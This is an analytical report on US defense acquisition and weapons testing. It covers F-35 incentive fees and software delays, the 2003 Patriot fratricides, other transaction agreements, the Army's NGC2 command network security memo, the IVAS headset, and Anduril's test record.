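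According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the contract for production lots 12 to 14 included a fee meant to reward on-time delivery, but it paid part of that fee for aircraft up to 60 days late, with the amount falling each day. Lockheed Martin earned a large share of the fee on lots 13 and 14. Average lateness then rose from 61 days in 2023 to 238 days in 2024, when all 110 aircraft were late.

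For lots 15 to 17, officials projected that Lockheed Martin would miss most of the fee for on-time delivery. The program rewrote the contract so that the company could earn some of the money in other ways. More than $100 million went to software laboratory capacity, and more than $100 million went to repairs, upgraded hardware and test stands. GAO objects that withholding the fee would have saved taxpayers millions. The objection is fair, although the laboratories and test stands were probably worth having. But the program funded them only after the company had failed to earn the money by delivering on time. Lockheed Martin told Defense One (2025) that it was investing in "business and digital transformation" to deliver faster.

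The aircraft bonus is a poor test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction because the jets were both late and unfinished. The fee may have been too weak to get the contractor to put more effort into meeting the schedule. GAO wants the program to tie its fees more closely to on-time production. If Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is right, a stronger delivery fee would be dangerous unless it also depended on tested performance.

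A different payment term comes closer to that. The program withholds about $5 million for each jet delivered unable to fight, and releases part of it when Lockheed Martin meets conditions such as validating that the weapons work. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 such jets, so it could have withheld as much as about $870 million.

Pratt & Whitney's engine contract rewarded passing quality tests and keeping assembly hours down, and penalized late delivery. The company earned between 37% and 78% of the available fee on lots 14 to 16. All 123 engines delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 155 days, but the penalties came to little more than $10 million, while the company earned tens of millions in fees. GAO counted seven major deviations from specification on the engine and 830 on the aircraft. Rewarding the company for passing quality tests may have kept the engine's count down,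 but an engine and a whole aircraft are too different for the comparison to show that it did.

Performance fees can also reward a contractor when performance doesn't improve, as one maintenance contract shows. Between 2020 and 2023, the F-35 program paid Lockheed Martin over $114 million, out of about $269 million available, to improve readiness and the supply of parts. Both generally stagnated or got worse, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The contract let the two sides adjust the raw figures for problems outside the company's control, such as damage caused by the military. In 19 of 39 periods, the adjustment to the readiness rate moved the company into a higher payment band. The company collected over $55 million in readiness fees, compared with the roughly $30 million it would have earned without the adjustments.

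The adjustments GAO reviewed appeared to follow the contract, and penalizing a company for its customer's mistakes would be unfair. But the adjusted figure reflects who was at fault under the contract, while a commander wants to know what share of jets can fly all their missions. That share fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025.

### F-35 software and its test record

In the *F-35 Lightning II* chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the operational test office (DOT&E) compares the latest three software versions for jets that have the older TR-2 computers.

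| Software version | Builds planned | Builds needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by the end of September 2025 | No |

The program planned ten builds and needed at least 28. Only one version came out on time, and it lacked some of its planned capabilities. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect this sort of tradeoff under schedule pressure, though one release is weak evidence.

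In February 2024 the operational testers halted their testing of 30R08, citing critical faults and unstable software. They allowed limited testing to resume in October, but dedicated operational tests began only in September 2025. In fiscal year 2025 they wrote 17 reports of software deficiencies, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E takes as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. Retraining a neural network would require at least as much integration and regression testing as this software work, which involved no retraining.

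The newer computers, TR-3, have gone worse. They were originally due in April 2023, Defense One (2025) reported, and their first job was to run capabilities that TR-2 jets already had. When the software proved unstable, the program disabled some combat functions and began accepting jets with the cut-down version in July 2024. By the end of September 2025 the US services had received 158 TR-3 jets, none of them able to fight, and testers had completed no dedicated operational test of the configuration. (GAO's higher count of 174 probably includes foreign customers' aircraft.)

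The program office had reason to accept the jets, since more than 100 might otherwise have sat at the factory and the services could use them for training. But Air Force officials told GAO that new jets without working combat software contributed to the fall in readiness in 2025.

### Test scope, fixes and data

The F-35 began production in 2006. It finished its initial operational tests in September 2023, and full-rate production was approved in March 2024. The statutory test requirement delayed that approval, but by then the Pentagon and its partners had been buying jets for most of two decades. This overlap between development and production, which the Pentagon calls concurrency, means a fault found in testing is already in hundreds of aircraft.

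GAO found 830 distinct cases in which Lockheed Martin had asked to deliver aircraft with major departures from the contract's specifications. As of March 2025, 475 remained open, some after 15 years. Many came to light in durability tests, which simulate long use, when parts cracked or wore out early. Program officials said most were low risk but could not produce data to support this because the details were spread across hundreds of documents. In June 2025 the program requested over $283 million, partly to correct some of these defects. The government can also close a case by accepting the defect and negotiating something in return, such as a lower price.

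Money also limits operational testing. The testers need eight fully equipped aircraft for most missions, which in practice means planning for 12, and funding and contracting delays have left them short. The cyber team ran only three of nine planned tests in fiscal 2025, mainly because it had lost staff but also because of the program's funding priorities. A contractor whose costs the government repays may be willing to support more tests, but the program office has to budget for them. DOT&E used its authority over test plans to push for that funding, requiring the program to specify the capabilities and operational tests for a future software version.

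The most demanding F-35 trials need a simulator, because no practice range can reproduce a modern air defense network with enough aircraft and missiles. The government owns the simulator, but the simulator needs Lockheed Martin's software model of the jet, F-35 In-a-Box, and each major release needs a new model. After the model for version 30R08, the program plans to fund only two more during the initial contract for the current upgrade. Any others will need new money and contract actions. DOT&E recommends funding a model for every release.

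When the government funds development, it usually gets broad rights to use the resulting technical data, but the company has to deliver only what the contract requires. Testers may therefore be unable to use a model of a jet's software, even if the government has the right to use it, because the contract didn't require the company to deliver it. The same problem could arise with training data for an AI system.

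Buying the missing items later is hard because there is only one seller. F-35 officials told GAO that maintenance targets were lower than the services wanted because the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations". The contractor would have the same leverage over a late request for data. GAO still counts access to technical data among the risks to the F-35's maintenance plan.

Some evidence about reliability is never recorded in a usable form. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the jet's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system does not record these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them, so the reliability figures miss them. Automatic recording would have been a small addition to the design if someone had specified it early.

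### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defense system is an older example of automation that the Army had tested, approved and sent to war. Early in the Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, published its review of the system in 2005.

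Patriot batteries did well in their main role. They engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the task force judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of the 11 total engagements. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but most of what was in the sky was friendly aircraft.

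A British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad, the Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

The failure looks very rare when counted per flight instead of per engagement. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one per 20,500. To show a lower rate with 90% confidence, testers would need about 47,000 friendly flights without a shootdown. Many of the wartime flights never came near a battery, so the risk per exposed flight was higher, and testers would need fewer flights to detect it. A test program focused on hitting missiles could therefore go well and leave the risk to friendly aircraft almost unmeasured.

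The danger was known, however. The task force said that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in training exercises and that the problem had not been fixed. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, later wrote that developmental and operational tests had also shown that it classified targets unreliably. The Army fielded the Patriot even though, in Hawley's account, neither the software upgrades nor the operator training adequately addressed this.

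The payment rule is hard to blame for the shootdowns. Repaying a contractor's costs makes a repair easier to order, as Bajari and Tadelis would predict, but an official still has to decide that the repair matters.

### Payment rule or slow development

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) blames much of the waste in weapons programs on a habit of "failing slow". The budget process encourages officials to award huge development contracts and commit money early so that they don't lose it to another program. They set requirements years ahead and pass early reviews based on paperwork and promises. By the time a test shows that the design does not work, so much money and so many reputations depend on the program that it is hard to stop.

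GAO calls this linear development. The alternative is iterative development, in which requirements change as prototypes show what is possible, and managers repeatedly ask whether the results justify more money.

Linear development causes trouble under very different types of contract. Raytheon developed OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, under a cost-reimbursement contract, and the Space Force canceled the program in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Navy ordered its Constellation-class frigates under a fixed-price-incentive contract, committed over $3.4 billion to six ships before completing the basic and functional design, and stopped work on four of them in November 2025. The Army bought nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets under other transaction agreements, and they are going into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs. Boeing lost billions of dollars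 developing the KC-46 tanker under a fixed-price-type contract and delivered it with a viewing system that needed a redesign.

These cases suggest that testing overlaps with production mostly because of linear development. A fixed-price contract would have made Lockheed Martin pay for more of the F-35's repairs, but the jets already built would still have had the faults. The company might also have argued harder over which repairs the contract required, or charged more at the start to cover the risk.

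The payment rule probably has more to do with the repeated software builds. Under a fixed fee, a thirteenth build doesn't reduce the developer's profit, and under an incentive fee it reduces profit by only a share of the build's cost. That weakens the incentive to test thoroughly before handing a build to the government. The program was also trying to finish software for two sets of computers at once, so the payment rule is only part of the explanation. The missing simulator models and flight records have a different source, since any type of contract can require a company to deliver them.

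GAO's latest annual assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs but does not compare their results by payment type. GAO found that programs take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. It expects that figure to rise because several major programs have postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates, or have not set new ones. Delaying a milestone but keeping the delivery date leaves less time in the schedule for operational tests and the repairs that follow. GAO also found that few programs test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment, which could reveal some faults before anyone builds hardware.

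The leading companies that GAO studied reassess each product's business case at least every six months and hold back their largest investments until they have validated a basic working design. The government could take this approach under cost-plus contracts by repaying the cost of a prototype and its tests, and committing to large orders only once the tests showed that the design worked. The F-35 program has kept its orders high instead. In 2024 Lockheed Martin delivered 110 jets, all of them late, against a demand of 153, and as of September 2025 the program's long-term plan showed no cut in production until 2032.

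## Other transaction agreements

A cost-plus contract like the F-35's normally follows the FAR, which supplies standard clauses on audits, termination and technical data. An OTA has very few standard clauses. The company and the government start with what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper", so testers can count only on the access that the two sides write into the agreement.

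Congress first allowed OTAs in 1989, for research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It later extended them to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Since March 2025, OTAs have been the default for programs on the software pathway.

### Who can get a prototype agreement

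The rules for prototypes are in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, section 4022 of title 10. A "prototype" can be a new use of commercial technology, so an AI product already on sale can qualify. The Pentagon may sign a prototype OTA if at least one of four conditions holds:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
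- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OTA.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Nontraditional contractors are meant to be firms that don't usually work for the government, but Microsoft counts as one, and supplying a single key technology can count as significant participation. About 94% of OTA money in fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to agreements reported to have significant nontraditional participation. Yet most of the weapon programs GAO examined had traditional prime contractors, such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin.

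The cost-sharing condition makes outside sources pay part of the cost of testing. If extra trials add $10 million to a project, those sources must pay about $3.3 million to keep their share at a third, whereas a contractor on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract would pay nothing.

Larger agreements need higher approval. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that the OTA is essential to the prototype's success. Above $500 million, the decision goes to a more senior official and Congress gets 30 days' notice. None of these conditions or approvals requires a test plan.

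### Completion criteria as the acceptance test

After a prototype project, the Pentagon can buy the product through a production OTA or a standard contract. It can skip a new competition if it chose the prototype's participants competitively and they "successfully completed" the project. The statute does not define success. The *Contracting Cone*, an online guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains Pentagon buyers, says each prototype OTA must state its own conditions for successful completion. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that under the Pentagon's 2023 guide, success can mean meeting the project's "key technical goals" or satisfying "success metrics" in the agreement.

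According to a Pentagon rulemaking notice reproduced on the legal website Justia (2022), the agreements officer, who manages the OTA, tells the contracting officer whether the prototype succeeded. For a follow-on award above $100 million, a more senior official must also determine in writing that the award meets the statute's requirements.

The completion criteria serve as the acceptance test because they are the only performance standard that section 4022 sets between a prototype and a production order placed without competition. Section 4171 still requires an operational test report for major programs, but not for many AI purchases.

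Suppose an OTA for drone-spotting software defines success as five correct detections in a row. If the trials are independent, software that is right 80% of the time will pass about a third of the time. Five straight successes support a claim of only 63% reliability at 90% confidence. Supporting a claim of 95% reliability at the same confidence would take 45 straight successes, which the same software would achieve about once in 23,000 attempts.

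The company and the program office both have reasons to prefer the easier test. The company could win production work without competing for it, and the program office could avoid months of source selection. Two programs in GAO's sample planned to use this route, and their officials said its main benefit was moving into production without competition.

The Pentagon may also judge one useful part of a prototype successful and move it into production while work on the rest continues. This makes sense for a radio that works by itself, but it is riskier for a target-recognition model that passed its tests with one camera and enters production before the drone that will carry it is finished.

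### What testers need in the agreement

The government has more freedom to ask for data and model access in an OTA than in a standard contract, but it has less to fall back on if it forgets. For an AI system, the agreement would need to cover at least these points:

| Subject | What the agreement should state | Likely result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Number of trials, conditions, pass mark and who judges | A successful demonstration may be enough |
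| Test data | Delivery of raw results and logs, including failures | Testers see the company's summary |
| Training data | A right to inspect examples and labels, even if the company keeps them | Testers cannot check whether the data match the mission |
| Model access | A working copy or connection for government testers, with the version identified | The company controls when and how tests happen |
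| Retesting | Which changes trigger a new test, who pays, and how long the right lasts | An updated model relies on old results |
| Subcontractors | The same rights for models and applications from other firms | The lead company cannot grant access to them |

The law gives GAO auditors a right to examine company records under most agreements worth more than $5 million, but testers cannot use that right to run a model. It generally does not cover companies that had no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year, which probably includes many newcomers. It also expires three years after the final payment.

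Some OTAs let the company withdraw without the government's consent, whereas under a standard contract generally only the government can end the work unilaterally. An OTA that allows withdrawal should specify whether the government keeps the model and may continue testing it after the company leaves.

Asking for everything in the table could deter some companies. Nontraditional companies have told GAO that they avoid Pentagon work partly because they worry about intellectual property, and a company whose main asset is a model may refuse to hand it over. Letting government testers run the model on the company's premises could be a reasonable compromise if the testers choose the inputs and keep the results.

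These terms also depend on the skill of the person negotiating them. Officials from one part of the Pentagon told GAO that they had turned down requests for production OTAs because they lacked experienced agreements officers. Even an experienced officer may not know that retraining a model can invalidate earlier test results, so the testers should help draft the agreement.

### GAO's study of 18 weapon programs

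For its 2025 study, GAO analyzed federal spending data for fiscal 2021 to 2024 and followed 18 weapon development efforts that used prototype OTAs. Twelve were Army programs in air and missile defense or long-range fires, and six were military space programs. GAO chose these groups because they used OTAs heavily, and cautions that the results do not generalize to other programs.

The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype OTAs in fiscal 2024 and about $2 billion to production OTAs. Many prototypes go into production under standard contracts instead, so the gap doesn't show that most prototypes fail. The Pentagon does not systematically track these contracts. For fiscal 2023 it gathered the information by hand and reported 48 of them, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and most of the others were OTAs.

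Ten of the 18 efforts had switched to standard contracts or planned to. Two planned to use follow-on production without a new competition, and two planned to deliver satellites entirely through successive prototype OTAs. The remaining four had no settled plan for production, including a howitzer program that the Army had canceled.

Officials said standard contracts gave them better insight into the contractor's costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. They also cited the government's termination rights, a shortage of experienced staff and a cultural preference for familiar contracts. Some Army officials had wanted to use production OTAs, but their leaders told them the programs were too expensive for that.

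These reasons are mostly about money and legal protection. GAO did not measure the quality of testing under either kind of agreement, so the ten switches do not show that OTAs produced bad tests. But the ten programs planned to use standard contracts for more development and testing before production, which left time to find faults after a successful prototype. An Army missile defense program, for example, did not take the faster route partly because its technology needed more testing.

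### The Army's command network and its security memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's effort to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics, airspace and other functions with software that shares data among them. AI tools can then help commanders to analyze the data. In July 2025 the Army announced a prototype OTA worth $99.6 million over 11 months with a team led by Anduril, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The team, which included Palantir and Microsoft, would equip the 4th Infantry Division. (The price was just under the $100 million threshold for higher approval, but the Army described the award as a continuation of an existing OTA, so the full agreement may have been worth more.)

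The Army later signed a second OTA with a team led by Lockheed Martin, which built the 25th Infantry Division a different data layer, the software that moves and organizes information.

On September 5, seven weeks after the first announcement, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype's security, wrote a memo calling for the system to be treated as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), Reuters' account of the memo carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that any authorized user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. Some outside companies' applications had not gone through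 an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau reports that Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

The memo leaked about a month later. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the report had helped the Army rank and reduce security weaknesses.

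Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, accused the leakers of bad faith. "We turned on all of the features that Lattice already had," he said of Anduril's software in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. If so, the repair may have been easy, but his reply also implies that the first prototype lacked those features. Palantir's answer does not contradict the memo either, since many of the faults were in other companies' applications or in the whole system's access controls. None of these replies described an independent retest.

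The memo is good evidence that an Army official could examine an OTA prototype early. Chiulli identified basic faults less than two weeks before soldiers first used the system in a live-fire exercise, when it was still cheap to change. But this was a security review, and the reported findings do not cover whether the AI tools gave commanders correct information.

The most worrying reply came from Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, who said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should raise such concerns in conversation. A conversation may well fix a fault faster, but on its own it leaves no record for a tester who joins the program a year later and needs to know which version had the fault and what the company changed.

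### What happened to the network after the memo

The 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a series of exercises. The May 2026 exercise involved over 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electronic attack, according to *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (Ceder, 2026). These figures measure the size of the exercise but not how often messages failed or the software gave a wrong answer.

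The Army seems to have acted on at least part of the memo. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026 each application had to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the system. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the network's defenses alongside the exercises. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving unusually and automatically quarantined it. This account comes from Army officials, but the checks they describe address the complaint about unassessed applications.

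In June, the Army chose Anduril's data layer for the whole network, citing ten months of feedback from both divisions. The choice came before the July exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, which *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) called the "culminating event" for validating the system at division scale. Some soldiers there temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the hardware performed so poorly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

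The hot hardware probably would not have changed a decision about data software. The Army also waited until the end of the exercise to declare the whole system ready to scale, although the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Still, choosing early reduced the Army's leverage, because Lockheed Martin will now help install Anduril's data layer, which would make it harder to switch if a later test went badly.

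Anduril won a five-year Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion on September 30, according to Ceder. The first $162.8 million will extend the data layer to I Corps, whose units may be thousands of miles apart in the Pacific. Anduril's main exercises had been in Colorado and California, while the May exercise linking Hawaii and the Philippines had used the system built by Lockheed Martin's team. The early fielding will therefore also test Anduril's software under new conditions. Most of the contract's value is in options, so the Army could require good results from I Corps before it commits more money.

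The prototype's completion criteria may not have governed any of these awards. The Army made the June award under a ten-year enterprise agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). When such an agreement already covers a company's products, the Army can buy them without using the follow-on authority in the prototype OTA, so even carefully written completion criteria could be irrelevant to the purchase.

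### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a version of Microsoft's commercial augmented-reality headset, adapted to show soldiers maps, sensor images and possible targets. Microsoft began work under a prototype OTA in 2018. In 2021 the Army gave it a production OTA that could run for ten years and was worth up to $21.9 billion.

The operational test came in 2022, after that award. DOT&E reported that most soldiers in the test had at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea, and that their acceptance of the headset was low. The Army had Microsoft redesign the headset. GAO reported in 2023 that hardware and software problems had delayed the program.

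The test did not prevent the production award, but it came early enough to limit the Army's losses. The Army had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6% of the $21.9 billion ceiling, by April 2025, when it stopped production. It had bought nearly 10,000 headsets by then, at roughly $140,000 each including development.

A better completion test might have saved much of that money. If the prototype OTA had required soldiers to wear the headset for a full mission without getting sick, the Army could have asked for the redesign before signing for production. The complaints were about comfort and usefulness, which soldiers can judge with a few dozen prototypes. The OTA is not solely to blame, however, because the Army could legally have written such a requirement or waited for the operational test.

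The Army used another OTA for the replacement. Anduril received $159 million for an initial prototyping period, which gives the Army another chance to set a demanding test before production.

### Whether OTAs weaken testing

Critics of OTAs can point to the missing default clauses and to premature production awards. Besides IVAS, GAO describes a computer system for government background checks that began under a prototype OTA in 2018. The responsible agency planned to deploy it fully in 2019 but ran into several delays. It still awarded a production OTA in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025. The prototype may have met its criteria, but if so, meeting them did little to show whether the full system would arrive on time.

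The argument for OTAs is that they allow testers to be involved earlier. Officials can share draft terms with a company and revise them together, whereas the FAR restricts such discussions during a competition. Officials in one program told GAO that their OTA had made it easier to reopen competition and add a deliverable. A tester could use the same flexibility to add a trial when a prototype fails in an unexpected way. Because prototype agreements are often short, the government can fund two designs and compare them in the field, as the Army did with NGC2.

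Prototype tests under an OTA can also lead the military to cancel a failing program. The Army signed an OTA in 2019 for a longer-range howitzer, but found that the turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. It paused testing in December 2022 and canceled the program in 2023. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology, not to the OTA.

For the prototype phase, this evidence supports the claim about earlier access more than the criticism, although the Army's decision to hold frequent exercises probably mattered more than the legal form of the agreement. The criticism is stronger when a program moves to production, because a weak definition of success can let a promising demonstration lead to a large order. Pentagon officials told GAO that a well-written OTA cannot make up for poor acquisition planning, which is presumably also true of a standard contract.

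A proper comparison would match similar programs under the two kinds of agreement and count the serious faults that testers found before and after production. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendation to track which prototypes lead to standard production contracts, which would help identify the programs to compare. The Pentagon would also need to record each OTA's completion criteria and how many trials supported the decision that a prototype had succeeded.

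## Venture-backed defense companies

Anduril was already selling its Lattice software when the Army signed the prototype OTA for its command network. Venture-backed companies often use investors' money to develop a product before the military contracts for it. The company therefore pays for the early tests and decides what they cover.

### Developing first and selling later

Traditional defense contractors typically wait for a customer to specify what it wants. Anduril promised instead to develop technology first and then sell it to the government (Albergotti 2025, *Anduril CEO*). WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* reports that the company has built about a dozen prototype products and bought the startups behind a dozen more, without always knowing whether the products would sell. By early 2026 investors had put in more than $6 billion. An Anduril board observer told WIRED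 that the company's yearly research spending was on the order of Lockheed Martin's $2 billion. Its executives expect several more years of losses.

Anduril's early employees built their first surveillance tower with the company's own money, partly from hardware-store parts, and drove to a desert site a few days each week to test their work. One of them recalls in the business magazine Colossus that the tower helped intercept nearly 1,000 pounds of marijuana, which earned the company a pilot program with US Customs and Border Protection. Anduril then sold the system at a commercial-style price with recurring fees for software and support, according to *Product-first defense startup playbook*, investor research by Sacra.

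The enterprise agreement that the U.S. Army signed with Anduril in March 2026 is a much larger version of the same arrangement. It sets prices in advance for products the Army treats as commercially available and replaces more than 120 separate purchases. Once the price is set, the company pays for any extra testing out of its own margin, as it would under a fixed-price contract.

Private funding also affects what government testers can see. Under Pentagon purchasing rules, a company that develops a product entirely at its own expense generally keeps control of the detailed designs and source code. The government paid for the F-35's development and was mainly missing items it had not ordered. With a privately funded drone, it may also lack the rights to such items, so testers who want the training data or a working copy of the model have to negotiate for them. The best time to negotiate is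 before the first large order, when the company most needs the sale.

### What a test campaign is worth to the company

Suppose a company expects $200 million in profit from a contract if its drone passes the buyer's trial. The drone has a 60% chance of passing. A $10 million test campaign, including repairs to whatever it turns up, would raise that to 75%. The extra 15 percentage points are worth 0.15 × $200 million = $30 million, so the company comes out $20 million ahead on average. In general, the campaign pays for itself if

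(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of passing without and with the campaign, V is the profit from the contract and c is the cost of the campaign. Here the campaign has to add at least five percentage points.

If the buyer holds no demanding trial, most of the $30 million gain disappears. A company that would pass an easy demonstration 98% of the time can raise its chance of passing by at most two percentage points. That increase is worth $4 million, so the company would lose money by spending $10 million to achieve it.

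The buyer's pass mark can matter as much as whether there is a trial at all. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of a hit on any one launch from 90% to 95%, and launches are independent. The value of that improvement depends on what the buyer asks for:

| Buyer's trial | Chance of passing at 90% | Chance of passing at 95% | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hit in five launches | 99.999% | Almost 100% | About $2,000 |
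| One hit in one launch | 90% | 95% | $10 million |
| Five hits in five launches | 59% | 77% | $37 million |
| 45 hits in 45 launches | 0.9% | 9.9% | $18 million |

The campaign is worth less in the hardest trial (the last row) than in the five-launch trial because 95% is not good enough for a run of 45. A company that reached 99% would pass 64% of the time, and going from 90% to 99% would be worth about $125 million. A hard trial can therefore justify a much bigger test budget, provided the company believes it can reach the standard and has the cash to try.

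The same calculation affects which tests the company runs. If the buyer's trial takes place in clear weather without jamming, months of work on resistance to jamming won't improve the chance of passing. A sensible company may do the work anyway because it wants repeat orders, or because its engineers don't want to send soldiers a weapon that fails. But that work is harder to justify in a budget meeting than preparation for a scheduled trial.

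### Funding rounds and disclosure

A first large order is worth more to a startup than the profit on that contract, because it makes it easier to raise the next round of money and win other customers. This gives the startup a reason to test thoroughly before the trial that decides the order. But a company with ten months of cash cannot run a 12-month test campaign, whatever the expected return. It may have to choose tests that will produce results it can show investors before the money runs out.

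A company can have far more money at stake in its valuation than in a contract. Investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion in late 2025. A 1% fall would have cost its shareholders $305 million on paper, more than the profit in the example above. The risk of such losses gives a company some reason to keep failures quiet and to avoid trials that outsiders will watch.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, has argued that venture capital's emphasis on speed and rapid growth is changing military norms. *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, an article in the newsletter Defense Tech Signals, accepts failed tests but objects to a company advertising battlefield readiness to win contracts and then describing the product as experimental when something breaks. The article, whose unnamed author writes as someone who has served in uniform, blames investors' timelines for pushing Anduril to sell in nearly every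 area of warfare before the company has proved itself in any of them.

The evidence for this is mixed. When an Anduril rocket motor exploded on a test stand in Mississippi in June 2026, the company confirmed it only after WIRED asked (The Next Web, 2026), though Anduril's chief operating officer then posted photographs of the damage. But in November 2025, Anduril published a video of its new Omen drone crashing, and there is no record of anyone prompting it to do so. Investors also do not seem to have minded the failures much. A few months after a run of bad press about failed tests, Anduril was seeking to double its valuation to $60 billion.

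Governments have their own reasons to keep weapons test results secret. Ukraine's armed forces restrict information about how weapons perform, and the German military at first cited security when it declined to discuss leaked trial results. If a test's results are not disclosed, that is therefore only weak evidence that investors are the reason.

A company can also publicize a true number that says little about the product it is about to sell. In August 2025 Anduril opened a building for mass-producing rocket motors and announced that it had test-fired more than 700 of them. All 700 came from an older prototyping lab where top engineers closely supervised the work, WIRED found, and only about half of the new building's equipment was in place and working. Those firings are good evidence about the propellant and much weaker evidence about motors from a new production line. (Anduril declined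 to answer WIRED's questions and said that some of the claims were inaccurate or misleading.)

### Anduril's failed tests and the missing total

Most of what the public knows about Anduril's testing comes from two investigations published in late November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*.

Reuters obtained an Air Force summary of tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that month. In one test, a military plane released an Altius, a winged drone that can carry a camera or a warhead, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in another test. Anduril had described the drone as battle-ready and says it has sent hundreds to Ukraine.

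Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost small reconnaissance helicopters, and the first model struggled against Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming at the time. It delivered a redesigned version, Ghost X, in December 2023. In early 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. The company attributed the crash to a rotor problem, which it then fixed.

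The Journal also reported problems with three other products. In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. More than a dozen failed to follow their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes the Journal's article. Crews towed boats to shore until 9 a.m. the next day. Navy personnel wrote in a routine follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, according to a passage quoted in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* on Law in Action, a blog hostile to Anduril. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In August, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, the uncrewed jet, before a planned test flight. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, a sympathetic account,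 mentions a nail found after a ground run. The same month, an Anvil, which intercepts other drones, crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

Other companies' boats have failed too. In a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters reported that August that Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had made the two boats.

Anduril replied that "we do fail … a lot", and does so deliberately. The company says that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that the press had picked out a handful of them. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* sets out the reply at length. The company says that during one Altius trial, checks at another site revealed a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, so engineers paused the demonstration, fixed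 the fault and flew successfully two days later. It also says it corrected the software fault behind the towed boats before testing resumed.

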